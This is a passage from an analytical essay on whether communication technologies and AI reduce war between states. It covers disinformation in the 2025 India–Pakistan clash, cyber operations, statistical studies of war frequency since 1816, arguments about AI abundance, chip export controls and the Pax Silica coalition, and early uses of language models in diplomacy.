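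False posts during the fighting cannot explain why it started. India had already responded to militant attacks by striking across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016 and inside Pakistan in 2019, and its response in 2025 followed the same pattern. Many of the best-known falsehoods, including the reports about Karachi, appeared after the first strikes. They could still have contributed to the later escalation, in which each country attacked the other's air bases. Joyojeet Pal, who studies social media at the University of Michigan, thinks the falsehoods had the power to bring the two countries "closer to war", according to a university news item by Hindi (2025).

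Pal's warning is plausible, but nobody has shown that a false report changed a military decision. Governments have radar, pilots' reports and satellite images, so commanders did not have to rely on television to know whether Karachi was burning. Public anger could have influenced them even if they knew the reports were false, but not everyone favoured force. Dawn's *Online foot soldiers* describes Pakistani users attacking celebrities who posted conciliatory messages, but it also notes some scepticism about military action before Pakistan retaliated, which it attributes to anger at the army over Imran Khan's imprisonment.

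The false reports may even have made it easier to stop fighting, because both governments declared victory and a public that believes it has won has less reason to demand more. The two armies' directors of military operations agreed to the ceasefire by telephone, and President Donald Trump announced it on social media before either government did. His post may have made it harder for either side to back out, though India denies that the United States mediated.

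India's and Pakistan's conflicting accounts of the May 2025 fighting could make their next crisis more dangerous. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz 2026) compares these accounts and considers how they could affect what happens next. If each government overestimates its chances next time, there may be no settlement that both would accept. Officials know more than the public does, and India's top military officer admitted three weeks after the ceasefire that India had lost some aircraft. But leaders who have told voters that they won easily may find it hard to accept terms that reflect what really happened.

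### Cyber operations below the threshold of war

The internet also gave states a way to spy on and sabotage each other without crossing a border. The most famous example is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The United States and Israel reportedly created it, partly as an alternative to Israeli air strikes. If cyber operations often replaced military ones, the internet would have made conflict less deadly, even without making states friendlier. But a cyberattack could also provoke a military response or help an army win.

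Kostyuk and Gartzke tested these possibilities on rival states between 2000 and 2010 and found that neither was common. Cyber and military campaigns mostly ran independently. Kostyuk and Gartzke give two reasons. Hackers may need months to find a weakness in a network, so it is hard to time an attack to coincide with a military operation. Hacking is also good for stealing secrets or influencing opinion, while a government that wants territory still has to send troops. Timing could become easier as software flaws become quicker to find.

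Evidence from Ukraine mostly suggests that cyberattacks have had little effect on the fighting. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) found that they did not noticeably change how either side fought in the conflict after 2014. In early 2022 hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites and attacked the country's largest bank, but Russia invaded anyway. On the day of the invasion, a cyberattack disabled part of a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian military used and knocked thousands of German wind turbines offline. In late March another attack reduced traffic on Ukraine's national telecoms network to 13 per cent of its pre-war level, but the company soon restored service.

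An article in War on the Rocks gives cyber operations a larger role. It argues that Russia spent years planting hidden access points in Ukrainian systems, met little resistance from other governments, and used this access in 2022 to weaken Ukraine's defences. Kostyuk and Gartzke wrote only months into the war and accept that more attacks might come to light. But both accounts agree that years of cyber operations did not achieve Russia's aims or remove its wish to invade.

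Cyber operations have rarely led to military escalation, and no cyberattack is publicly known to have started a war between states on its own. One doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, found that a state that loses data to hackers may respond with a low-level threat or military action. It also suggests that rivals avoid the most serious kinds of attack because they fear escalation. Attackers can often deny responsibility, which gives the victim a reason or an excuse not to retaliate.

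Secrecy makes cyber weapons poor signals, however. A government can let its rival see its troops mobilise, but if it reveals how it could break into the rival's network, the rival will fix the weakness. Japan had the same problem in 1904, when it could not prove its strength to Russia without giving away its war plan. Cyber operations therefore do little to help rivals agree on who would win a war.

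Stuxnet remains the best example of a cyber operation replacing force, but only temporarily. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the Natanz enrichment plant that Stuxnet had damaged.

War does not necessarily cut the connections that people hoped would prevent it. In 1858 President Buchanan hoped that states would keep the telegraph open in wartime for the good of all nations, but the Russian and Ukrainian armies sometimes kept the internet running because it helped them fight. Kostyuk, Lindsay and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Interdependence*, used data on internet outages to study how the two countries treated the networks they shared. Disruption was more likely when armies were advancing quickly. When the front was static, both sides had reason to leave connections working, because they could use them to coordinate their forces, gather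 intelligence and deceive the enemy.

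## The number of wars since 1816

If the telegraph, trade, radio and the internet had together made war much less likely, the number of wars between states should have fallen as these spread. The English historian Henry Buckle thought he saw such a fall around the time of the first Atlantic cable. He wrote that "for a very long period wars have been becoming less frequent", and noted that Britain had recently had nearly forty years of peace. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting research, quotes him while criticising similar conclusions about the decades since 1945.

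The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace" because the great powers had not fought a third world war. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war was in decline. Statisticians have since disagreed about whether the decline is real.

### Clauset's test of the long peace

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Aaron Clauset (2019) asked whether a simple model could have produced the Correlates of War list of wars between states. The list contains 95 wars that began from 1823 to 2003, an average of one every 1.91 years. In the model, a new war is equally likely to begin in any year, and its size is drawn at random, regardless of the date. Statisticians call such a model stationary because its rules do not change over time. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, proposed both assumptions in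 the 1940s.

The sizes of wars, like the gaps between conflicts, follow a power law, so enormous wars are rare but always possible. Clauset's estimate implies that roughly 30 per cent of the wars that reach any given size above about 7,000 battle deaths go on to reach ten times that size. Because enormous wars are so rare, several quiet decades can easily occur by chance.

Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, as a quarter of the 95 wars he studied did. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping the real dates of all 95 wars and giving each war a size drawn at random from the list. In 62 per cent of these simulations, a period of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars. He estimated that the post-war pattern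 would have to last about another 100 years before researchers could distinguish it from chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The 62 per cent figure counts quiet periods anywhere in the two centuries. If 24 large wars began at random times over 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would fall specifically between 1940 and 2003 is about 10 per cent. This second figure is too low, because people chose those years after seeing that they were quiet. The simulation keeps the real dates of the wars, so it tests whether wars became smaller, not whether they became less frequent. Clauset tested frequency separately and found that the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate.

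His results make a dramatic change unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. He suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, which would have left the world total about the same.

### Evidence of a break around 1950

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also studied 95 interstate wars, but they modelled wars of all sizes rather than only the largest and found a change in the pattern of battle deaths. Their best estimate for the year of the change is 1950, the start of the Korean War, after which wars tended to be less deadly. The date is uncertain, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates.

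In an earlier analysis on a University of Oslo blog, Nils Lid Hjort reported that the median war killed 11,808 people in battle before 1945 and 5,330 afterwards. Among wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, he found the clearest break in 1965. His estimates imply that the share of these wars growing tenfold fell from about 35 per cent to 12 per cent. According to a simple test, chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a hundred. But Hjort had picked 1965 because the difference was greatest there, and only 14 of these wars came later. A general check that did not look for any particular kind of change could not rule out a constant pattern.

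Céline Cunen told the university's research magazine, Apollon, that it was already possible to say the world had become more peaceful. Her claim goes further than the 2020 result, which concerns how many people were killed in wars, not how often wars began.

*Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) looked for any number of breaks, using data that included civil and colonial wars as well as interstate ones. It found one break shortly before the First World War and another shortly after the Second in the Correlates of War data. This suggests that the period from about 1910 to 1950 was unusually violent, and that the later decades may have been partly a return to normal. Some of the analyses also found breaks in the 1830s and 1990s.

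These dates do not fit the spread of communication technology very well. The telegraph network was already decades old in 1910, and home radio spread between the world wars. The 1990s do match the spread of the internet, but the Cold War had also just ended.

The result can also depend on whether researchers divide deaths by world population. According to the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel found that wars became smaller from 1950 only when they made this adjustment. Dividing by population is reasonable for estimating one person's risk of dying in battle, but Clauset objects that the population has grown so much that this method almost always shows a decline, even if states are as willing to fight as before.

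### Braumoeller on how often conflicts begin

To judge whether a technology prevents war, how often states start fighting matters more than how many people die. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured this by dividing the number of conflicts by the number of opportunities for conflict, meaning pairs of states that could realistically fight. He explained the method in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity.

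The measured rate of conflict depends heavily on which pairs of states are counted. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945, which made 1,275 possible pairs, and its 193 members today make 18,528. Most of these pairs, such as Paraguay and Myanmar, have no practical way to fight each other, so dividing the number of conflicts by all possible pairs would make conflict appear to fall steeply. Braumoeller instead chose pairs by estimating how far each state could reach, given its strength.

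Leaving aside the world wars, the median rate at which conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half, according to a book passage in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). The book counts militarized disputes rather than wars. It includes only those in which both sides used force, a limit adopted after Pinker objected that a warship firing missiles at a helpless country was unlikely to start a war.

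Some versions of Braumoeller's test also show a smaller fall around the Cuban missile crisis. The Moscow–Washington hotline opened the next year, but the superpowers were also becoming more cautious and starting to negotiate arms control, so the hotline may not have caused the fall.

The long rise in the number of wars before 1990 is less certain than the absence of a decline. The Correlates of War list includes only twenty-odd states for 1816, almost all in Europe, so the early figures leave out much of the world's fighting. Okamoto and colleagues, whose data also seem to show conflict becoming more frequent, warn that the records may have missed some older conflicts.

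Braumoeller found no change in the tendency of wars to escalate. He estimates that if the world continues to have 50 wars a century, there is a 13 per cent chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). He thinks conflict depends largely on international orders, which are groups of states with shared rules, such as the Western alliance. These orders help keep peace among their members but make war with outsiders more likely.

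### Conflicts between states in 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project with records back to 1946, counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, a lower threshold than the Correlates of War Project uses. It recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in its records (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026).

The program counted 65 conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, also a record. In 57 of them, a government was fighting an armed group rather than another state. Thirteen of the 65 caused at least 1,000 battle deaths that year, the program's threshold for a war.

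The eight interstate conflicts differed greatly in size. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths worldwide. The others included four days of fighting between India and Pakistan and, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), clashes between Thailand and Cambodia. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts six interstate conflicts in 2025, up from three in 2024. It treats the fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States as a single conflict.

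Some of the eight conflicts were also connected. Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict Trends* that three involved Israel and that several old border disputes elsewhere had turned violent. The rise continued in 2026 with a war between the United States and Iran. Three bad years cannot show that the long-term risk has changed, but they came when more people were online than ever before, so any effect the internet has in preventing conflict was not enough to stop this increase.

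### Why the total cannot isolate one technology

Suppose a war begins every two years on average, and a new technology cuts this rate by a quarter, from 0.5 wars a year to 0.375. With *T* years of records before the change and *T* years after it, we would expect 0.125*T* fewer wars in the second period. But the difference also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.875*T*) if wars begin independently of one another.

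Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of finding one that does not exist. For this, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

0.125*T* = 2.8 × √(0.875*T*), so *T* = 2.8² × 0.875 ÷ 0.125² ≈ 440 years.

They would therefore need about 440 years of data from before the technology and another 440 from after it. With 80 years of each, they would expect 40 wars before and 30 after, and would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. To have an 80 per cent chance with the same 80-year periods, the technology would have to cut the number of wars by more than half. In reality one war can lead to another, which makes the totals vary more, so they would need even more data.

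If researchers counted disputes instead, and 30 began each year, about seven years of data on each side would be enough to detect a fall of a quarter, on the same assumptions. But even a clear fall in the total would have several possible causes. Broadcasting began less than sixty years after the first lasting Atlantic cable, and nuclear weapons followed about 25 years later. Studies that compare pairs of states, such as those on the telegraph and air freight, can therefore reveal more about a single technology than the world total can.

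### Why the great powers have not fought since 1945

The case for a real change is strongest for wars between great powers, although Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Pinker calculated that, at the rate from 1495 to 1945, a 65-year period with at most one war between great powers had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. Braumoeller considered only wars that involved most of the great powers, which had about a 2 per cent chance of starting in any given year. At that rate, the chance of seventy years without one is 24 per cent (0.98⁷⁰), and it would fall to 5 per cent only after about 150 years. Luck could therefore reasonably explain the absence of another world war, but it is a less convincing explanation for the rarity of smaller great-power wars.

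Besides luck, researchers have four main explanations, all based on changes that took place between 1945 and 1951. The United States built nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibited states from using force against one another's territory. West Germany and Japan had democratic constitutions by 1949. The United States committed itself to defending Western Europe that year and signed a security treaty with Japan in 1951. Because these changes came so close together, we cannot tell which mattered most by comparing the years before and after 1950.

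The four causes also supported one another. American occupation helped establish democracy in West Germany and Japan, American nuclear weapons protected both countries, and American forces helped enforce the rule against conquest by driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. If the United States had withdrawn after 1945, the other three causes might have developed differently.

Individual cases help a little in choosing between the explanations. Neither shared democracy nor American protection can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war, so nuclear deterrence is the most natural explanation. But deterrence did not stop India and Pakistan from fighting in 1999 and 2025, though it may have kept those conflicts small. Democracy and American protection are better explanations for the peace between France and West Germany, since West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its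 own. The rule against conquest could explain why states have seldom annexed their neighbours since 1945, but the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war, did not prevent the Second World War.

None of the four is necessary for a long peace. The great powers mostly avoided war with one another for about four decades after Napoleon's defeat, as O'Hanlon notes in *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world*. They had no nuclear weapons or American protection, and most were monarchies. They relied on regular consultation, known as the Concert of Europe, which broke down in the 1850s while the telegraph was making consultation faster.

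The explanations may become easier to separate if the causes they propose stop changing together. SIPRI describes the norm against conquest as "under severe strain", and O'Hanlon questions whether the United States will keep its international role. If both the norm and the American role weaken and the great powers still avoid war, there will be stronger evidence that nuclear deterrence explains the peace.

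## The claim that AI abundance will ease great-power rivalry

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, expects AI to remove much of what states fight over. In 1912, Marconi similarly predicted plentiful wireless power and an end to war. Most explanations of the peace among great powers since 1945 concern what stops states from fighting even when they have something to fight over.

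### What Hassabis and Amodei expect

In the TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis argued that life is ultimately zero-sum as long as resources are limited, meaning that one side can gain only what another loses. He called this "a major source of conflict", though not the only one. He hopes AI will help scientists develop fusion power, much better batteries, and superconductors, which carry electricity without loss. Energy would then cost "basically zero". People could use it to desalinate sea water, or to split sea water into hydrogen and oxygen to fuel rockets that could reach the minerals in asteroids. Hassabis calls this "radical abundance".

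When Perrigo objected that land is finite, Hassabis limited his claim to resources. He said people would probably still want power, and politics would have to deal with this. He also thought the infrastructure for mining asteroids would take decades to build. In February 2026 he said a "new golden era of discovery" was 10 to 15 years away, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*. Even on his timetable, the great powers would face at least a decade of rivalry before that era began.

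Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI will do a great deal to cure disease and reduce poverty. But he sees no strong reason why it should favour peace, since both sides in a conflict can use it. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Eventually its adversaries would do better to give up the competition and accept a share of those benefits.

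Hassabis's argument works no matter who creates the abundance, while Amodei's requires the right side to be ahead, and two rivals can't both be ahead.

### Wars over oil

Oil is a good test of the premise that scarcity causes conflict, because modern armies and economies need it and only some countries have much of it. In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding examines a century of violence between states and concludes that countries do not start major wars to get oil. An aggressor would have to invade, occupy the oil fields and withstand retaliation from other states. It would also damage its relations with the oil companies whose help it needs.

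Meierding finds fewer than twenty minor clashes over oil, which she calls "oil spats", including the dispute over the Falkland Islands. She thinks oil is a misleading explanation for the Iran–Iraq War and for the Chaco War of the 1930s between Bolivia and Paraguay. Countries fought campaigns for oil in the Second World War, but the fighting had begun for other reasons. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 comes closest to a war for oil, though she thinks Iraq had other motives too.

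Some of this depends on how one classifies wars. Japan was already fighting China when it attacked the United States and seized oil fields in South-East Asia in 1941, so the attack counts as a campaign within an existing war. It still brought another great power into the fighting, and Japan might not have attacked if it had not been short of oil.

Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, agrees that people exaggerate the danger of wars to seize oil. But according to a Belfer Center summary of his research, between one-quarter and one-half of wars between states since 1973 had some connection to oil. Colgan (2013) describes eight ways oil can contribute to conflict, only one of which is seizing reserves. Oil money can keep an aggressive leader such as Saddam Hussein in power, or pay for armed groups abroad, as Iran's does for Hezbollah. Civil wars in oil-producing states can spread. States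 may fight to stop a rival from dominating the market, or over pipelines and shipping lanes. Resentment over foreign workers in oil states can help extremists recruit, and importers may refuse to cooperate against a government whose oil they want.

Levi reports Colgan's finding that petrostates, which get at least a tenth of their national income from oil, were 56 per cent more likely than other states to get involved in wars. The figure seems to refer to militarized disputes, most of which never become wars. Petrostates averaged 0.69 disputes a year, compared with 0.44 for other states. The estimate that one-quarter to one-half of wars are connected to oil is also imprecise, because a war connected to oil might have happened anyway.

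If Meierding is right, nearly free energy would remove a motive that has rarely led to war. Colgan's research gives Hassabis more support, because cheap fusion power would reduce the income that pays for some petrostates' aggression. But losing that income could also be dangerous, because a government as dependent on oil and gas as Russia's may prefer to fight while it can still afford to. AI could also create the same problem as oil money, which frees some rulers from having to please their citizens. A leader whose income came from data centres would likewise need taxpayers and workers less.

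In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow identified 107 motives behind 94 wars since 1648 that involved a great or rising power. He classed 58 per cent of the motives as a desire for standing, 18 per cent as security, 10 per cent as revenge and only 7 per cent as material interest. These are one scholar's judgements, and motives can be hard to separate, since a king who conquered a rich province for glory also gained its taxes. But even if Lebow missed half of the material motives, they would still be a small minority.

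Territory is harder to assess because the Correlates of War record has no separate category for resources. It classifies what a state wants from a dispute as a change in territory, policy or regime, so it cannot show how often states wanted land for its resources. In the best-known recent conflicts, resources were not the main issue. Russia wants to control Ukraine's territory and foreign policy, India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran mainly over its nuclear programme. Cheap energy would probably not have settled any of these conflicts.

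### What abundance cannot supply

Economists use the term positional goods for things whose value depends on other people having less of them. International rank is an example, because only one state can be the most powerful, however rich they all become.

A state's security depends partly on its strength relative to its rivals. Suppose state A's chance of winning a war against state B equals its share of their combined military strength. If A has 60 units of strength and B has 40, A's chance is 0.6. If AI makes both states ten times stronger, A's chance is still 0.6. Neither is safer, and a war would probably be more destructive. However, some weapons can make both sides more secure. A submarine that can survive an attack and strike back deters a rival even if the rival has more submarines.

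Production of the most advanced chips is concentrated in Taiwan, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. If AI made such chips easy to produce elsewhere, outsiders would have less reason to fight over Taiwan's factories. But the Chinese government claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips, and AI could not give two governments final authority over it at the same time. Other countries might also be less willing to defend Taiwan if they no longer needed its chips, which could make an invasion more tempting.

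States have sometimes sold territory, but abundance could make such deals harder. When Russia sold Alaska in 1867, it had many uses for the $7.2 million. A government that already had nearly everything money could buy would gain little from the payment, but it might care as much as ever about territory and rank.

Abundance could also lower the cost of war. In the first bargaining example, war cost each side 10 and the bargaining range was 50–70. If robots could cheaply rebuild whatever a war destroyed, the cost might fall to 4 for each side while the prize kept its value. The range would then narrow to 56–64, so a smaller mistake could lead to war.

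Abundance could also make war less attractive, because people with long and comfortable lives may be less willing to risk them. But armies might send machines instead. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports interviews with senior American national security experts, who warned that AI could make going to war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

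### Fast and uneven gains

Each invention Hassabis hopes for could also give one state an advantage over others. Pruet and colleagues note that superconductors can detect the faint magnetic disturbance from a submarine's metal hull. Better superconductors could help navies find nuclear-armed submarines, which are central to nuclear deterrence for Russia and three NATO countries. Better batteries would let drones operate for longer. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that a country that quietly got fusion onto the grid first could "own the economy of the world".

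A country that falls behind may therefore see its rival's abundance as a threat. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one of which leads in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The lagging nation cannot catch up, so it can either wait or attack to cripple the leader's AI. If the benefits of AI grow gradually with computing power, the lagging nation would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, an attack becomes more attractive. In an intermediate case, AI improves suddenly in one area, such as breaking into computer networks, but not in others.

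The commitment problem explains why an abrupt gain in power can cause a war that a gradual gain would not. In the earlier four-period example, B attacked because A's chance of winning jumped from 0.6 to 0.9, which made war (worth 150 to B) better than waiting (at most 120). If the chance instead rose in equal steps, to 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9, B could still get 80 by fighting in the second period (0.3 × 300 − 10), so A would have to leave it at least that much. Waiting could then be worth up to 180 to B, and it would have no reason to attack, even though A would end up just as strong.

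Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, cited by Pruet and colleagues, world productivity doubles in three years if AI as capable as people requires only 2,500 times as much computing as the largest training run so far. If one great power had most of that growth to itself, power would shift much faster than it did when Germany was losing ground to Russia before 1914.

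A government acts on what it expects, so it can start a war over a mistaken belief about AI. AI progress is also hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not the discoveries an AI model makes inside it. If a government cannot tell whether its rival is about to make a breakthrough, it may assume the worst, or it may wait because it sees no clear sign of danger.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war over AI. Under Powell's condition, bargaining would fail only if the shift in power were larger than the enormous losses both sides would avoid by keeping the peace. The worst danger therefore comes from advances that could take away the weaker side's ability to retaliate, such as reliable detection of its submarines. Short of an open attack, a state that is behind could also try to steal its rival's models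 or sabotage its data centres, and hope to avoid retaliation.

Power transition theory suggests a problem with one possible solution, keeping rivals roughly equal. It holds that war between great powers is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. If the theory is right, parity between the United States and China could be more dangerous than a clear American lead. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits AI because AI affects the economic and political sources of power that the theory covers. The paper clarifies the theory but does not test it.

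### Chips as a contested resource

The pursuit of AI has already created a scarce resource for states to compete over. Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. Chinese companies got around the rules by renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

In November 2026 the United States issued a rule to stop this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent anyone from using data centres in third countries to evade existing restrictions. Under the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips if it knows they will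 go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. The rule took effect on 19 November and gave data centres that already served such companies 90 days to get a licence.

It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore had investigated a local company, Megaspeed, for suspected false declarations about exported servers. The administration announced the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump said the two countries had "a very good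 relationship", while members of Congress wanted stricter controls.

In December 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers but kept newer models off limits. The Elcano Royal Institute calls this a "moving gap", in which China may buy a chip once a better generation is available, and the income helps Nvidia develop the next one. China gets more computing power but stays behind by an estimated 6 to 18 months. If the United States cares mainly about this gap, making chips more plentiful will not end the contest, because both countries cannot be ahead at once.

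China also has leverage. It refines almost 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two other metals used in electronics.

Meierding argues that states seldom go to war to capture oil, and the same is probably true of chips. Chip factories are even harder to seize and run than oil fields, because they need machines, materials and software from several other countries. The greater danger may be that a state cuts off a rival's supply, as the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941. A rival would need chips less urgently than Japan needed oil, since an army can fight without the latest AI models. That could change if governments come to believe that computing power decides who wins wars.

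### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains for AI. *Pax* is Latin for peace, and the name recalls the Pax Romana, the peace Rome imposed through its dominance. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds the name ironic because the coalition's purpose is to compete with China. The launch announcement compared computing with the oil and steel of the last century: "The 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it" (quoted in Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains*, 2026).

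The two-page *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions peace only in its title and does not mention China. Its signatories promise to reduce "excessive dependencies", to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", and to act against overcapacity and unfair dumping, two common American complaints about Chinese industry. They also say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration is not binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute considers that it introduced no new policies.

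Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*. India joined later, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers in India described the coalition as a club whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Combs (2026) reports in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that American officials announced new initiatives at the US Institute of Peace in June 2026.

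In November ten members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration covers ports, energy systems and communications as well as chips, according to the Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026). It does not create binding joint export controls against China. Singapore signed in the same week that the United States listed it as a place from which chips might leak to China, so membership does not guarantee unrestricted access to chips.

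China's foreign ministry responded that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain.

Pax Silica resembles Amodei's plan more than Hassabis's hope, because it tries to secure a lead and share the benefits with friendly countries. But it lacks the offer to adversaries that is supposed to end the rivalry in Amodei's plan. The two declarations don't explain what China would gain by accepting second place, or how it could be sure of getting it.

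### Sharing the gains

Hassabis's case is stronger if abundance gives rivals a reason to compromise while they still compete for rank. A richer country has more to lose in a war, and research on the capitalist peace found less conflict between developed neighbours, though not between distant states. AI could also create so much new wealth that the leading country could give its rival a large share and still be far better off.

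The four-period example, with its sudden shift in power, shows how such a deal could prevent a war. Suppose peace would also let A use AI to create new wealth worth 100, which a war would destroy. If A gave B 40 of this and kept 60, waiting could be worth 160 to B, more than the 150 it could expect from war, so B would have no reason to attack.

But A would also have to keep its promise after it became strong. By then B could get only 20 by fighting, so A could keep the whole 100 and B would have no good response. If B expected this, it would attack at the start, as it did before.

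B would have more reason to trust A if it controlled something that A's AI industry needed, such as refined minerals. If A broke its promise, B could cut off the supply, and A would lose the whole 100 instead of saving 40. China's rare earths and the advanced chips that the United States and its partners control could give each country this kind of hold over the other. But each government sees its own dependence as a weakness. The United States formed Pax Silica partly to replace Chinese minerals, and American chip controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips. If both succeed, they will be safer from economic pressure, but each will find it harder to make a believable promise to share what AI produces.

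France and West Germany pooled their coal and steel, but they had a common protector and a common enemy. The United States and China have neither, so they would need another way to hold each other to a deal.

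## AI systems as advisers and mediators in diplomacy

Two rivals have to find a deal they both prefer to fighting before they can hold each other to it. Some researchers think AI can help by working out what each side might accept, drafting compromises and advising leaders in a crisis. Most of this research uses large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### What diplomats use and what researchers are testing

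According to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, foreign ministries around the world already use AI for routine work such as writing speeches. More ambitious uses are mostly experiments. The American State and Defense departments are trying out their own systems, Britain is working on AI that plans negotiations, and researchers are testing whether AI can draft peace agreements.

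One practical problem for negotiators is the volume of text. When 193 countries negotiated a recommendation on the ethics of AI at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, the process generated 55,000 comments. At the launch of MOVE 37, a Harvard project on AI in negotiation, former UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos said AI could have helped to map where each country stood, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). The project is developing tools that gather research, transcribe and translate talks, and track each party's position.

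AI systems could help negotiators notice a deal they had missed. Suppose two states are bargaining over a border and over sanctions. The first values the border at 80 and the sanctions at 20, and the second values them the other way round. Splitting both issues evenly gives each state 50, but if each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 80. This trade is obvious with two issues but much harder to spot with twenty issues and several governments. Fearon's model leaves the problem out because it assumes that both sides can see every possible settlement.

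Using AI to simulate the other side is more speculative. Andrew Moore, of the Center for a New American Security, expects diplomats to test their plans on chatbots that imitate leaders such as Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping. A good imitation would help with the problem of private information, but a chatbot trained on Putin's speeches would mostly reproduce what he wants others to believe about him. Andrew Reddie, who runs a risk and security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told Michigan Public that rivals have an advantage over the United States because it publishes much more than they do. They could therefore simulate Washington more accurately than it could simulate them.

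### The CSIS simulator for the war in Ukraine

The best-known attempt to use AI in a particular negotiation comes from the Futures Lab at CSIS, which receives funding from the Pentagon's AI office. The lab began with a study of past agreements, *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (February 2025). Researchers gave a language model the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. The model searched them for relevant passages before it answered, which makes invented facts less likely. General models can also misread diplomatic language. When the lab asked one about deterrence in the Arctic, the model speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs.

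The researchers asked their questions in a fixed order, starting with what past agreements had in common, then what was important for Ukraine according to the articles, and then what could obstruct a deal. Finally, they asked for three draft agreements, from minimal to comprehensive.

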